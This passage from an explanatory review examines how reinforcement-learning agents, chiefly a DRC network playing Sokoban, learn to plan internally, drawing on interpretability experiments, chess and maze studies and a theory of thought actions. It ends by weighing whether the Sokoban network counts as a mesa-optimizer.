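Probes can show that a network stores its future moves, but not how it computes them. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed the weights of a DRC(3,3) and partly reconstructed its planning algorithm. They published the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They studied the network from the 2024 work on thinking time and pacing. Bush and colleagues probed a different network with the same design, trained on the same unfiltered levels.

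### Path channels

Each of the DRC's channels holds one number for every square, so an investigator can view it as a map of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 maps and found that many mark routes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a square stands out if the agent will later push a box right from it.

| Group | Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction |
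| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Moves in two or more directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The agent's next move, at its own square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The agent's next move, on every square |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations. Predictions from the objects alone had a correlation of 21%, so these channels mainly reflect what will happen later.

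Some path channels are short-term and predict roughly the next 10 moves well, while others are long-term and predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. Seven of the 20 box channels are long-term.

The network needs both short-term and long-term channels because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. The short-term "right" channel marks the square for the first push, and a long-term "down" channel stores the second push. While the "right" mark is present, it strongly inhibits the short-term "down" channel. After the first push, the mark disappears and the long-term channel can transfer its move to the short-term "down" channel.

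The network carries most of this information forward in its layers' outputs rather than in the memory values c described earlier. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced c with its average at the start of every move, performance fell by 21%, but the network solved no levels when they did the same to the outputs.

### How a route grows

The encoder, the part of the network that first processes the picture, detects boxes, targets and the agent from a few squares away. It does this with kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every square. In a "box right" channel, the kernels mark squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target, which gives each route a short segment at both ends.

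Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, lengthen these pieces. A simplified version of the rule shows what they do. Let R(s) be the strength of "push right from square s" and D(s) the strength of "push down from square s". Leaving out the other two directions, R(s) changes as follows:

forward: R(s) gains a × R(square to the left) + b × D(square above)

backward: R(s) gains a × R(square to the right) + b × D(square to the right)

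The forward line applies because a box that moves right from the square to the left of s, or down from the square above s, arrives at s and could then move right. The backward line applies because a box that needs to leave the square to the right of s could have reached that square from s. The weight for going straight, a, is larger than the weight for turning, b, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

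These kernels encode how a move changes a box's position, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as a transition model, the part of a planner that predicts the next state. The rule would also extend routes past targets and through walls, but the encoder and the object channels prevent this by adding negative values there.

On a 20 by 20 level, routes had grown 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target by the fourth tick. Longer routes take more ticks, which partly explains why thinking time helps.

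To act on a box's route, the network has to turn it into moves for the agent. An agent that pushes a box down stands one square above it, so one "agent down" channel copies a "box down" channel and shifts it up a square. The agent channels also grow routes from the agent to the boxes. The local next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's square, and the pooled ones spread it across the board for the final part of the network to read. After the move, the encoder detects the new positions and erases the arrow the agent just followed.

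### How the network abandons a blocked route

The kernels that lengthen a route can also remove it. If a is 0.8 and R has a value of −0.9 at a wall, the square to the left of the wall loses 0.72. A route with a strength of 0.6 there falls to −0.12 and starts to weaken the next square along. The negative value travels back in this way until another route can take over. (The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

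Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20 by 20 level. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It continued straight because the kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, then turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative values spread back from the second wall and weakened the route at the junction. The route then grew along the turn it had not taken earlier and met the route coming from the box.

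To test whether the negative values caused the change, they made the values near the second wall positive. The network then drew a route through the wall. They also looked for similar cases in 512 levels, choosing moments when a route lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making that square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They point out that negative values in short-term channels have other uses, such as avoiding dead ends, so some of those cases aren't backtracking.

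This is stronger evidence for Bush and colleagues' second condition than their examples of discarded routes, because the signal starts at the obstacle, and reversing it makes the network keep a route it would otherwise have dropped. It is direct evidence about walls, but not about more complicated failures, such as a box blocking the agent's way to another box.

### Two equally good routes, tick by tick

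On one board, the agent can get a box to its target by pushing it down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are the same length.

| Tick since the start | What happens in the path channels |
|---|---|
| 2 | Parts of both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" are about equally strong at the box |
| 2 to 8 | The routes grow from both ends, along straight lines and around corners, until negative values stop them |
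| 6 | "Down" suppresses "right" at the box's square |

Tick 6 is the last one before the agent's second move. From then on, the network follows the route that starts with "down".

The choice comes from connections between the short-term channels. Each direction strengthens itself and weakens the other directions on the same square, an arrangement known as winner-takes-all. A simple version with invented weights shows how it turns a tiny difference into a decision:

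d′ = d + 0.5d − 0.5r

r′ = r + 0.5r − 0.5d

Here d and r are the strengths of "down" and "right". Their difference doubles with every update. If they start at 0.52 and 0.50, they are 0.83 and 0.19 after five updates, and r falls below zero after the sixth. In the real network, "down" wins the tie because it strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does.

When Taufeeque and colleagues set the connections between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes remained active. The long-term channels don't compete in this way, so a plan for a later push can survive even if it conflicts with the next push.

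On this board, two routes exist at the same time and one suppresses the other, although Taufeeque and colleagues suspected in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not compare several plans. But the routes compete square by square, and the network chooses between them at the box two ticks before they stop growing. The network can therefore choose between alternatives without first completing them and predicting the outcome of each.

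### Testing the account

An explanation of a few illustrated boards may not hold for ordinary play, so Taufeeque and colleagues ran several tests on the standard levels. In the first, they cleared the memory of selected channels at every move, replacing its contents with what the network would compute from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still do quick calculations but could not build up a plan over many moves.

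| Channels affected | Number | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% ± 2.8 |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% ± 1.9 |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% ± 2.4 |

The third row is the important comparison because it holds the number of cleared channels at 37, and clearing more channels would be expected to do more damage. Clearing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as clearing 37 others. The 10.5% loss from clearing the others is still too large to ignore, and it shows that some useful information is stored outside the channels that hold the network's plans.

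Taufeeque and colleagues next tried to make the agent choose a different move by changing its activations. They tested this on 10,000 moves and compared the results with those of the 2024 probes, using the same looser standard, under which any alternative move counts.

| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, pooled | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Next action, local | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
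| Box channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Box probe (2024) | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent probe (2024) | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

The scores near 100% are unsurprising, since those channels lie just before the final decision. Changing the box channels worked only slightly better than using the box probe, and the two error ranges overlap. (The probe's score is 77.8% in one version of the 2024 study and 82.5% in another.) Changing the agent channels worked much better than using the agent probe. The agent channels scored lower than the box channels partly because they affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push one.

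Taufeeque and colleagues also checked whether the same structure appears when training starts from different random weights. They wrote a program that labels channels by how well those channels predict future moves, and ran it on four more DRC(3,3) networks. On the original network, the program identified the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%, so its counts are approximate. It found 21 to 28 box channels in each new network, compared with 31 in the original. All four new networks had short-term channels, long-term channels and the extension kernels, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The algorithm therefore seems to be a regular product of this design and training.

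The competition between directions develops early. In saved copies of the original network, it was absent for the first 10 million training steps and fully formed by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. After that, the connections grew stronger but kept the same pattern. The benefit of thinking time also appeared early.

### Repairing the network on larger boards

If Taufeeque and colleagues understand the algorithm, they should be able to predict where it fails and fix those failures. They tried this on boards much larger than the 10 by 10 boards used in training.

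The final part of the DRC accepts only boards of the training size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer, which let them run the rest of the network on boards of any size. The adapted network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. It also solved simple zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on every larger one, however much thinking time it had.

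This happens because a route's activations in the path channels fade as the route gets longer, and disappear after about 10 to 15 squares. The network was trained on small boards, where the kernels never had to carry a route further.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights that update the layers' outputs by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, and a 40 by 40 version of the level with the blocked route. They give the factor as 1.4 in the main text, but 1.2 is the safer figure, because in the appendix 1.2 is the factor that worked, and at 1.4 the network's plan gets stuck in a loop on the 40 by 40 level.

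The earlier example, with a = 0.8, suggests why the factor matters. If a route's strength is multiplied by 0.8 at each square, only 3.5% remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 gives 0.96, which leaves 54% after 15 squares and 20% after 40. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12, so every route gets stronger as it grows, including those the network should drop. The real network has limits on its activations and many interacting kernels, but at 1.4 it failed in much the same way. It could no longer backtrack, and the rest of its activations became chaotic.

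The repair supports the diagnosis that routes fade, but it doesn't isolate the extension kernels as the cause, because Taufeeque and colleagues scaled all the weights that update the outputs, not only those between path channels. Scaling just the path channels' kernels worked less well, which suggests that some channels outside the path group also help maintain long routes.

### What makes one route win

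Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activation strength of the path channels to the value function of a search program. This strength determines which route survives, and the extension kernels pass strength and weakness along the route. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this strength "sort of a value function".

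This signal differs from the reward that trained the network, which penalizes every step and so favours short routes. The scores reported in 2024 confirm that the penalty was 0.1, not the 0.01 that Guez and colleagues used. The network solved 99.3% of the unfiltered levels with an average return of 10.52. Solving a level earns 14 before penalties, so step penalties must have totalled about 3.4 per level. That is 34 steps at 0.1 each, which is plausible for levels with a median solution length of about 30. A penalty of 0.01 would imply 340 steps, but an episode stops at 120.

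Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether a path's strength depends on its length. They built a level with two routes to the target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and wrote most of both routes into the network's outputs. When two squares were missing from each, both routes reached the target, and the longer one won because it arrived with a higher activation. When three squares were missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the shorter one won.

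Under the training reward, the longer route is worse. Its six extra pushes add 0.6 in penalties and, with a discount of 0.97, reduce the present value of the finishing reward by 17%. The network still chose it when the researchers gave that route a head start. Its choice depended on how soon and how strongly a route connected, not on the route's total length.

This rarely causes trouble in normal play. Routes grow by about one square per layer, so a shorter route usually connects first and suppresses the longer one. The network therefore usually takes the shorter route, although Taufeeque and colleagues found no penalty for extra steps in the signal that selects between routes. Their claim that length has no effect on this signal is based on a single specially prepared level, so it needs more tests.

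The critic's estimate should reflect the step cost, because training fits it to the actual return. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels, but they haven't shown this. The agent's moves depend on the policy output, and nobody has found evidence that the network uses the critic's estimate to choose between routes.

Path strength is therefore a "value function" only in a loose sense. It selects routes but doesn't estimate how much reward each one will bring. The published abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* omits the term and claims only "part of a learned transition model". In the longer paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, which a later section examines.

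### How far the algorithm resembles bidirectional search

Bush and colleagues compared the network's planning to bidirectional search because they saw routes grow from both boxes and targets. The kernels confirm that routes grow from both ends, but the network's planning differs from bidirectional search in other ways.

| Part of the method | Textbook bidirectional search | The DRC |
|---|---|---|
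| State | A full arrangement of the player and all boxes | Route maps that treat each box separately |
| Extension | Applies legal moves to states on a list | Extends many routes at once with the same kernels |
| What to extend first | Follows a fixed order or an estimate of distance | Goes straight before turning, with other preferences not yet explained |
| Joining | The two searches reach the same state | Two pieces of a route meet on the board |
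| Choosing a plan | Compares total costs | Lets the strongest direction suppress the others |
| Guarantee | Can guarantee a shortest solution, under suitable conditions | None |

Search programs and the DRC represent the state differently, and this difference matters most in Sokoban. When a search program moves a box, it creates a new arrangement of the whole board, so it can immediately check whether that box blocks another. The DRC plans a route for each box on a shared map, so it needs another way to coordinate the routes. Long-term channels let two boxes use the same square at different times, but they don't explain how the network chooses the order of the boxes.

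Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't explain the order in which the agent moves boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save steps. They also found that shifting the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no clear reason. For unknown reasons, routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares instead of spreading in every direction.

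Some of the answers may lie in the 21 unlabelled channels. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, because several of the path channels predict the next move almost perfectly. But they could predict it that well even if the unlabelled channels had a small direct effect, so the argument isn't conclusive. The unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels, where an account of the network's planning would be most useful.

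## Testing for planning beyond Sokoban

The evidence from probes, interventions and weights comes almost entirely from DRC(3,3) networks playing Sokoban. These networks have a memory laid out like the board, and hasty moves can make a puzzle unsolvable, so this may be an unusually favourable case for finding planning. Researchers have also looked for planning in other networks, other games and language models, but their tests differ and few of the results are as strong.

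### Other networks on the same puzzle

Bush and colleagues examined three more networks in their appendices, all trained on Sokoban by the same model-free method. Two are DRCs that arrange their nine layer computations per move differently. DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times, while DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once, so it is an ordinary recurrent network with no extra ticks. After 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of new levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%.

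Probes could read the arrows in both networks, and writing new arrows changed the agents' routes. The thinking-time test was less clear. Five thinking steps let DRC(9,1) solve 5.3% more medium levels, but DRC(1,9) solved only 0.8% more. On a set of 1,000 levels, that would be eight levels, too few to rule out chance. This test alone would have given an investigator little reason to look for a plan inside DRC(1,9).

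In DRC(9,1), the box arrows were clear in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's arrows in layers 8 and 9. Changing the box route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the box plan but only layer 6 can change it. A test of whether an agent uses its plan may therefore fail if it intervenes only on the layer where the probes are most accurate.

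The third network is a ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory, trained for 250 million steps. Its box arrows became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and its agent arrows up to about the sixteenth. This order is consistent with computing the box pushes first and the agent's path second. In two of four illustrated levels, the box arrows formed a full solution by the tenth block. Interventions at the first block worked very well, using vectors four times the usual strength.

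That last result is hard to interpret, because the first block is not where the probes decode the plan most accurately. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network makes a rough plan there and refines it later. But "never" is the correct label for every wall square, so early in the network the "never" vector may partly mean "wall". An agent avoiding a wall that isn't there would also take the long route. Bush and colleagues call their ResNet evidence preliminary, and checking whether the network now represents the altered squares as walls would strengthen it.

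### The same kind of network in Mini PacMan

In Mini PacMan, the player walks through a maze eating food while ghosts chase it. After the player eats a power pill, the ghosts flee and the player can eat them for 20 turns. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on random 13 by 13 mazes for 250 million steps. They found little when they probed for the agent's direction as in Sokoban. After some experimenting, they limited the labels to the next 16 moves, and probes on single squares could then decode which squares the agent would cross. The probes needed a 3 by 3 patch to decode the direction as well.

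The decoded paths were mostly connected, and they often led to a pill or an edible ghost. The network changed large parts of these paths as it played and seemed to evaluate several at once. Bush and colleagues think it plans towards a nearby target instead of a fixed number of moves ahead, which would explain why the 16-move labels gave fairly low scores.

These results don't establish that the agent plans. Bush and colleagues did not alter the activations, so they have no evidence that the agent follows the decoded paths. An agent with a simple rule, such as walking to the nearest pill, would also have a predictable path. The game may also require little planning, since MuZero played Hamrick and colleagues' version almost as well without search as with it.

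Bush and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't answered whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment", but they outline how to test for planning in another game, using Breakout as the example. An investigator could guess that the agent's plan is a list of the bricks it will remove with its next ten hits. The investigator would then probe the agent for that list and check whether the planned bricks form a hole through the wall. The last step would be to edit the list so that the hole is somewhere else, and see if the agent drills there.

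### Foraging in a world the agent can't see

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that see only a small part of their surroundings. The environment, ForageWorld, is a 96 by 96 grid with lakes, cows to eat and predators to avoid. The agent sees 9 by 11 squares at a time, and its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The main agent was a recurrent network with 512 units, trained with PPO, a standard model-free method.

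In a new arena, the trained agents first walked in widening loops around their starting point. Later they went straight back to food patches they had found. They preferred patches they had visited more recently, where they had seen more cows and eaten less often, and they avoided patches where they had met predators. A linear decoder could also use an agent's network activity to predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance.

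Simmons-Edler and colleagues reasonably call this behaviour "planning-like", but it doesn't meet Bush and colleagues' three conditions. The decoded future positions are the closest thing to a plan, but they are not a sequence of actions. A decoder might also beat the baseline, which uses the average distance travelled, even if the network stores only the agent's current position. For example, an agent at the eastern edge of the arena can't go farther east, so its current position helps predict where it will be later.

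The position forecasts also depended on an extra training task, in which the network learned to output the agent's current position. Without that task, the decoder did no better than chance, so the reward alone did not produce the representation that the decoder read. Removing the task also lowered performance in large arenas, but not in small ones.

The agent may not meet the second condition, because it could choose among patches by scoring each remembered place without predicting what would happen on the way. The third condition remains untested because the main experiments did not alter the network's activity. Networks without memory did much worse, but in this world an agent needs memory just to know where the food is.

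### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found much stronger evidence in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. They studied its policy network without the search. This network receives one position and outputs a probability for each move. It is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, with 15 layers and separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

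This network's developers trained it to match the results of tree searches run with an earlier network, much as MuZero trains its policy prior, so it did not come from model-free learning. It may have learned to look ahead by copying a planner. But when it plays without the engine's search, any look-ahead has to happen inside the network.

In one chess puzzle, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it decides on the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this prediction on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a smaller network doesn't.

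The researchers ran Leela on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board that made it choose a different move, then copied the activations of one square from the second run into the first, a method called activation patching. At layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the square altered on the board, the most important other square gave an average reduction of only 0.55.

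They also traced how this information travels. One attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares, often carries it from the landing square of the second move back to that of the first. Setting just one of this head's values to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads carry information along the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from carrying information away from the square where the piece would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, which suggests the network computes what the piece could do from there.

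A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network. Leela therefore represents future moves, uses them, and apparently considers some of their consequences. Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested for look-ahead further into the future, to the player's third and fourth moves. The signal for the fourth move was weak but stronger than in an untrained network. On 609 puzzles with alternative lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, which would be expected if it considers both. The results varied a lot with the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the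 opponent recaptures on the square the player has just moved to, as in the knight example.

Even a network that finds the right move by looking ahead may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations after each layer through Leela's final policy stage to see which move the network would choose at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, they found the same signs of look-ahead, though the causal effects of look-ahead were somewhat smaller.

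The later layers tend to favour safe moves, but 87.3% of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced one late layer's sensitivity to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of them. The training objective does not explain the failures, because the search that produces the training targets would have put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. An intervention can therefore show that a plan influences an agent without showing that the plan determines the move, so the test is worth repeating on positions where the agent fails.

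### A maze network with a movable goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 15 convolutional layers. Other researchers had used model-free reinforcement learning to train it to find cheese in random mazes, where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

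Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network mark where the cheese is. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. They could also often send the agent to a new part of the maze by raising just one of 32,768 activations. This worked less reliably far from the usual route to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better.

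These experiments show that the network represents a goal and that this representation affects the agent's path, but not that the network plans. The cheese is visible in the picture, so marking its position requires no prediction, and Mini and colleagues did not report probing for the squares the agent would cross. They found that the agent was more likely to choose cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. This suggests a shortcut, since a planner that compared routes would use the number of steps. The network might still plan its path once it has chosen a goal, and square-by-square probes like those used in Sokoban could test this.

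### Language models and thoughts as actions

Language models trained by model-free reinforcement learning can learn to write out long reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, for example, writes this reasoning in a separate block, which the program that checks the answer ignores. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Josiah Hanna and Nicholas Corrado ask why training would reinforce actions that receive no reward.

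The thought MDP extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, by adding a thought state τ and thought actions that change it. At each step, the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. A thought action leaves the world's state s unchanged and earns no reward, but it can affect what the agent does next because the policy depends on both s and τ.

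A perfect policy would never think, but training starts with an imperfect one, which may act better in one thought state than in another. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, a procedure that repeatedly calculates the value of the current policy and then picks the best action in every state. In state s with thought state τ, the values are:

ordinary action a: r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′, τ)]

thought leading to τ′: γ v(s, τ′)

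Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, three steps to the left of a goal that gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. Its policy is to always walk left in thought state 0 and always walk right in thought state 1. If the agent starts in thought state 0 and steps right, its policy will take it left again, so that step is worth 0. Policy iteration therefore chooses to switch to thought state 1, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.729 because the agent will then walk to the goal.

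After a few more rounds, the policy in thought state 0 has learned to walk right from the squares nearer the goal. Stepping right immediately is then worth 0.9² = 0.81, and the agent stops thinking there. In Hanna and Corrado's version, which has ten squares, the agent had stopped thinking in every square by the tenth round.

The starting policy determines whether thinking appears. If the agent also walked left in thought state 1, the thought would be worth 0 and training would not favor it. Hanna and Corrado prove that policy iteration replaces an ordinary action with a thought only if the old policy does better after the thought, that is, if v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ). With a discount factor of 0.9, the thought has to raise the value by more than about 11% to make up for the delay.

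In this theory, a thought is a step of policy improvement in that it replaces the agent's current way of acting with a better one, but only in its current situation. MuZero's search also improves on the policy prior before a move, but it does so by predicting the results of actions. A thought needs no prediction and may just switch the agent to a skill it already has.

An agent that learns by trial and error also has to come across useful thoughts. Suppose it finds the goal 1% of the time in its first thought state and 20% of the time in its second, and thinking has a 10% chance of switching it from the first to the second. Thinking first then gives it a 2% chance of success, which is better than 1%. If thinking switched the state only 1% of the time, the chance would be 0.2%, and thinking would not help the agent find the goal.

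The proofs assume that rewards are never negative and that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. Sokoban's step penalty breaks the first assumption. An agent penalized for moving but not for thinking could keep thinking just to delay the penalty.

### Testing the theory on sums and a small grid

Hanna and Corrado tested 11 open language models on sums of five four-digit numbers, with 1,000 sums in each condition. In the "thinking" condition, they added the intermediate sums to the prompt. Accuracy rose in every case, for example from 0.3% to 28.5% for Tulu-2-7b and from 5.1% to 96.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

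These results show that the language models answer better after useful thoughts, as the theory requires. But Hanna and Corrado wrote the thoughts themselves, and the last thought left only two numbers to add. The test doesn't show how often a language model would write such steps on its own, and Hanna and Corrado did not then train these models with reinforcement learning.

In a 5 by 5 grid, a transformer first learned by imitation to walk to the lower-right corner after outputting "A" and to the upper-left corner after outputting "B". The letters had no effect on the grid. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for visiting the lower-right corner and then the upper-left, a task it had never practised.

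The pretrained agent that could output letters learned fastest. It learned to output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. Agents without pretraining learned nothing, whether or not they could output letters. A pretrained agent that could not output letters learned much more slowly. It found that taking two or three steps down also triggered its habit of walking to the lower-right corner.

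None of this requires planning in Bush and colleagues' sense. The letter "A" activates a skill without comparing possible futures. Written reasoning can contain a real plan, but investigators need to check whether the language model follows it, for instance by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes to match. A language model might also plan within its activations before it writes anything, and the experiments on sums don't test for that.

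### Conditions that may favour learned planning

The table separates what these studies tested from what they only suggest.

| Condition | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated computation, through recurrence or depth | Bush and colleagues could read and alter arrows in networks with one layer run nine times, nine layers run once, or 24 blocks and no memory | Experiments suggest that several arrangements work, but not how much computation is necessary |
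| Spatial structure | In Sokoban and chess, networks store future moves at the matching squares | Conjecture, since no comparison isolates it |
| Varied levels | Remembered solutions are little use when the layout keeps changing | Conjecture, since the tests with fewer training levels measured success, not plans |
| Irreversible errors | Looking ahead prevents pushes that ruin a Sokoban level | Conjecture |
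| A suitable starting policy | Hanna and Corrado's theorem and grid experiment | Proof and experiment, but only for separate thought actions |
| A planner to imitate | Leela learned from search results and looks ahead | Conjecture, since Jenner and colleagues had no matching network trained without search |

The starting policy matters for a language model that has to discover useful thoughts, but it may matter less for planning inside a network. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRCs developed the same planning structure when trained from several sets of random weights.

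The role of spatial structure in planning is hard to judge because this structure also makes plans easier to find. The recurrent network in ForageWorld has no memory laid out like a board to guide a probe, so it is unclear whether the network lacks a plan or stores one in a form nobody has looked for.

It would be easier to test whether irreversible errors matter. Researchers could train two DRCs on the same boards, one with the usual rules and one whose player can also pull boxes, and then run the same probes and interventions on both. If only the DRC trained with the usual rules formed long routes before moving, that would be direct evidence that irreversible errors favour planning.

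## Deciding whether a learned planner is a mesa-optimizer

The evidence that DRCs plan does not settle whether they are mesa-optimizers, because a network can form and revise plans without an explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues expected the question to be hard. They wrote in 2019 that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition and that researchers could see too little of what happens inside neural networks. They also thought that mesa-optimizers would appear mainly in more advanced systems than those of the time. Their working definition still gives an investigator five questions to ask about an agent:

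1. Does it have a space of options?
2. Does it search that space?
3. Does it have an objective?
4. Does it represent the objective explicitly?
5. Does the objective select what the agent does?

### The claim to have found one

In July 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, released their trained DRC(3,3) as a "model organism", a simple case for other researchers to study. They presented it to safety researchers as a replica of a mesa-optimizer that Guez and colleagues had already found. Guez and colleagues did not use that term in their 2019 paper, and Hubinger and colleagues introduced it later that year.

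The evidence did not yet justify calling the network a mesa-optimizer. The 2019 definition depends entirely on what happens inside the network, but the announcement described only behaviour, such as thinking time and pacing, and said that the details of the internal planning "remain mysterious".

By 2025, the team had traced much of the mechanism and made a stronger claim. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether "agentic mesa-optimizers exist". The word "agentic" excludes an earlier candidate. Oswald and colleagues had argued in 2023 that transformers can perform linear regression on examples in their input, and so minimize a prediction error while they run. Taufeeque and colleagues object that this isn't agentic behaviour. Their own network acts in an environment, and they point to a planning process and a learned value function inside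 it.

An appendix to the paper lists four parts that every search algorithm needs, and the main text describes something similar to each in the DRC.

| Part of a search | A* | MuZero | Nearest thing in the DRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | Board positions | Learned hidden states | Path channels and object channels |
| Transition model | Rules of the game | Dynamics function | Plan extension kernels |
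| Rule for what to expand next | Distance so far plus estimated distance to go | Score from values, visits and the policy prior | Stronger kernels for going straight than for turning |
| Value function that picks the final plan | Length of the finished path | Backed-up values, which drive the visit counts | Strength of the path channels |

The last row fits least well. According to the appendix, the value function picks a plan once the search ends, but on the board with two equal routes, the DRC settled the first push while both routes were still growing. Taufeeque and colleagues' conference slides define search as an algorithm that "considers many plans" and picks the best by some criterion, but their clearest examples of competition inside the network involve only two routes. The DRC therefore meets most, but not clearly all, of its investigators' own criteria for a search algorithm.

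### Applying the definition to the Sokoban network

| Clause | Verdict | Finding that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Space of options | Met | The path channels held two routes for one box at the same time |
| Search | Partly met | Negative values from a wall removed a route and let another grow, but nobody has seen the network compare complete solutions |
| Objective | Partly met | Targets strengthen routes, obstacles weaken them and the strongest wins, but the step cost appears to play no part |
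| Explicit representation | Open | Nobody has isolated a part that scores routes separately from the kernels that build them |
| Selection of behaviour | Met, if path strength counts as the objective | The network chose the longer of two routes when researchers gave it a head start |

The options in the first row are routes for single boxes, which the 2019 definition is broad enough to include. A reader who requires the options to be complete solutions, including the order of the boxes, would have to mark that clause open too.

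The clauses about the objective are the hardest to judge. Hubinger and colleagues describe the relation between the two objectives with a pair of formulas:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

In the first formula, training looks for the weights θ whose policy π_θ has the highest expected score on the base objective. In the second, the trained system picks the policy with the highest expected score on its own objective. The second formula is a simplification because it assumes the system optimizes perfectly.

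For the Sokoban network, O_base is the expected return, but nobody has written down O_mesa. An obvious candidate, "connect every box to a target", doesn't predict that a longer route will beat a shorter one after a head start. A more accurate formula would have to include how soon and how strongly the pieces of each route connect, so it would describe the network's procedure more than a goal.

"Explicitly represented" could mean at least two things here. On a loose reading, the network only needs to contain some quantity that generally rises as a route approaches success and that determines which route the network keeps. Path strength qualifies, so the DRC is a mesa-optimizer on this reading. On a strict reading, the network needs an identifiable part that could score any option it is given, as MuZero's reward and value outputs do. No one has found such a part in the DRC, so it is unproven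 whether the network is a mesa-optimizer in this stricter sense.

### Is it only a heuristic for grids?

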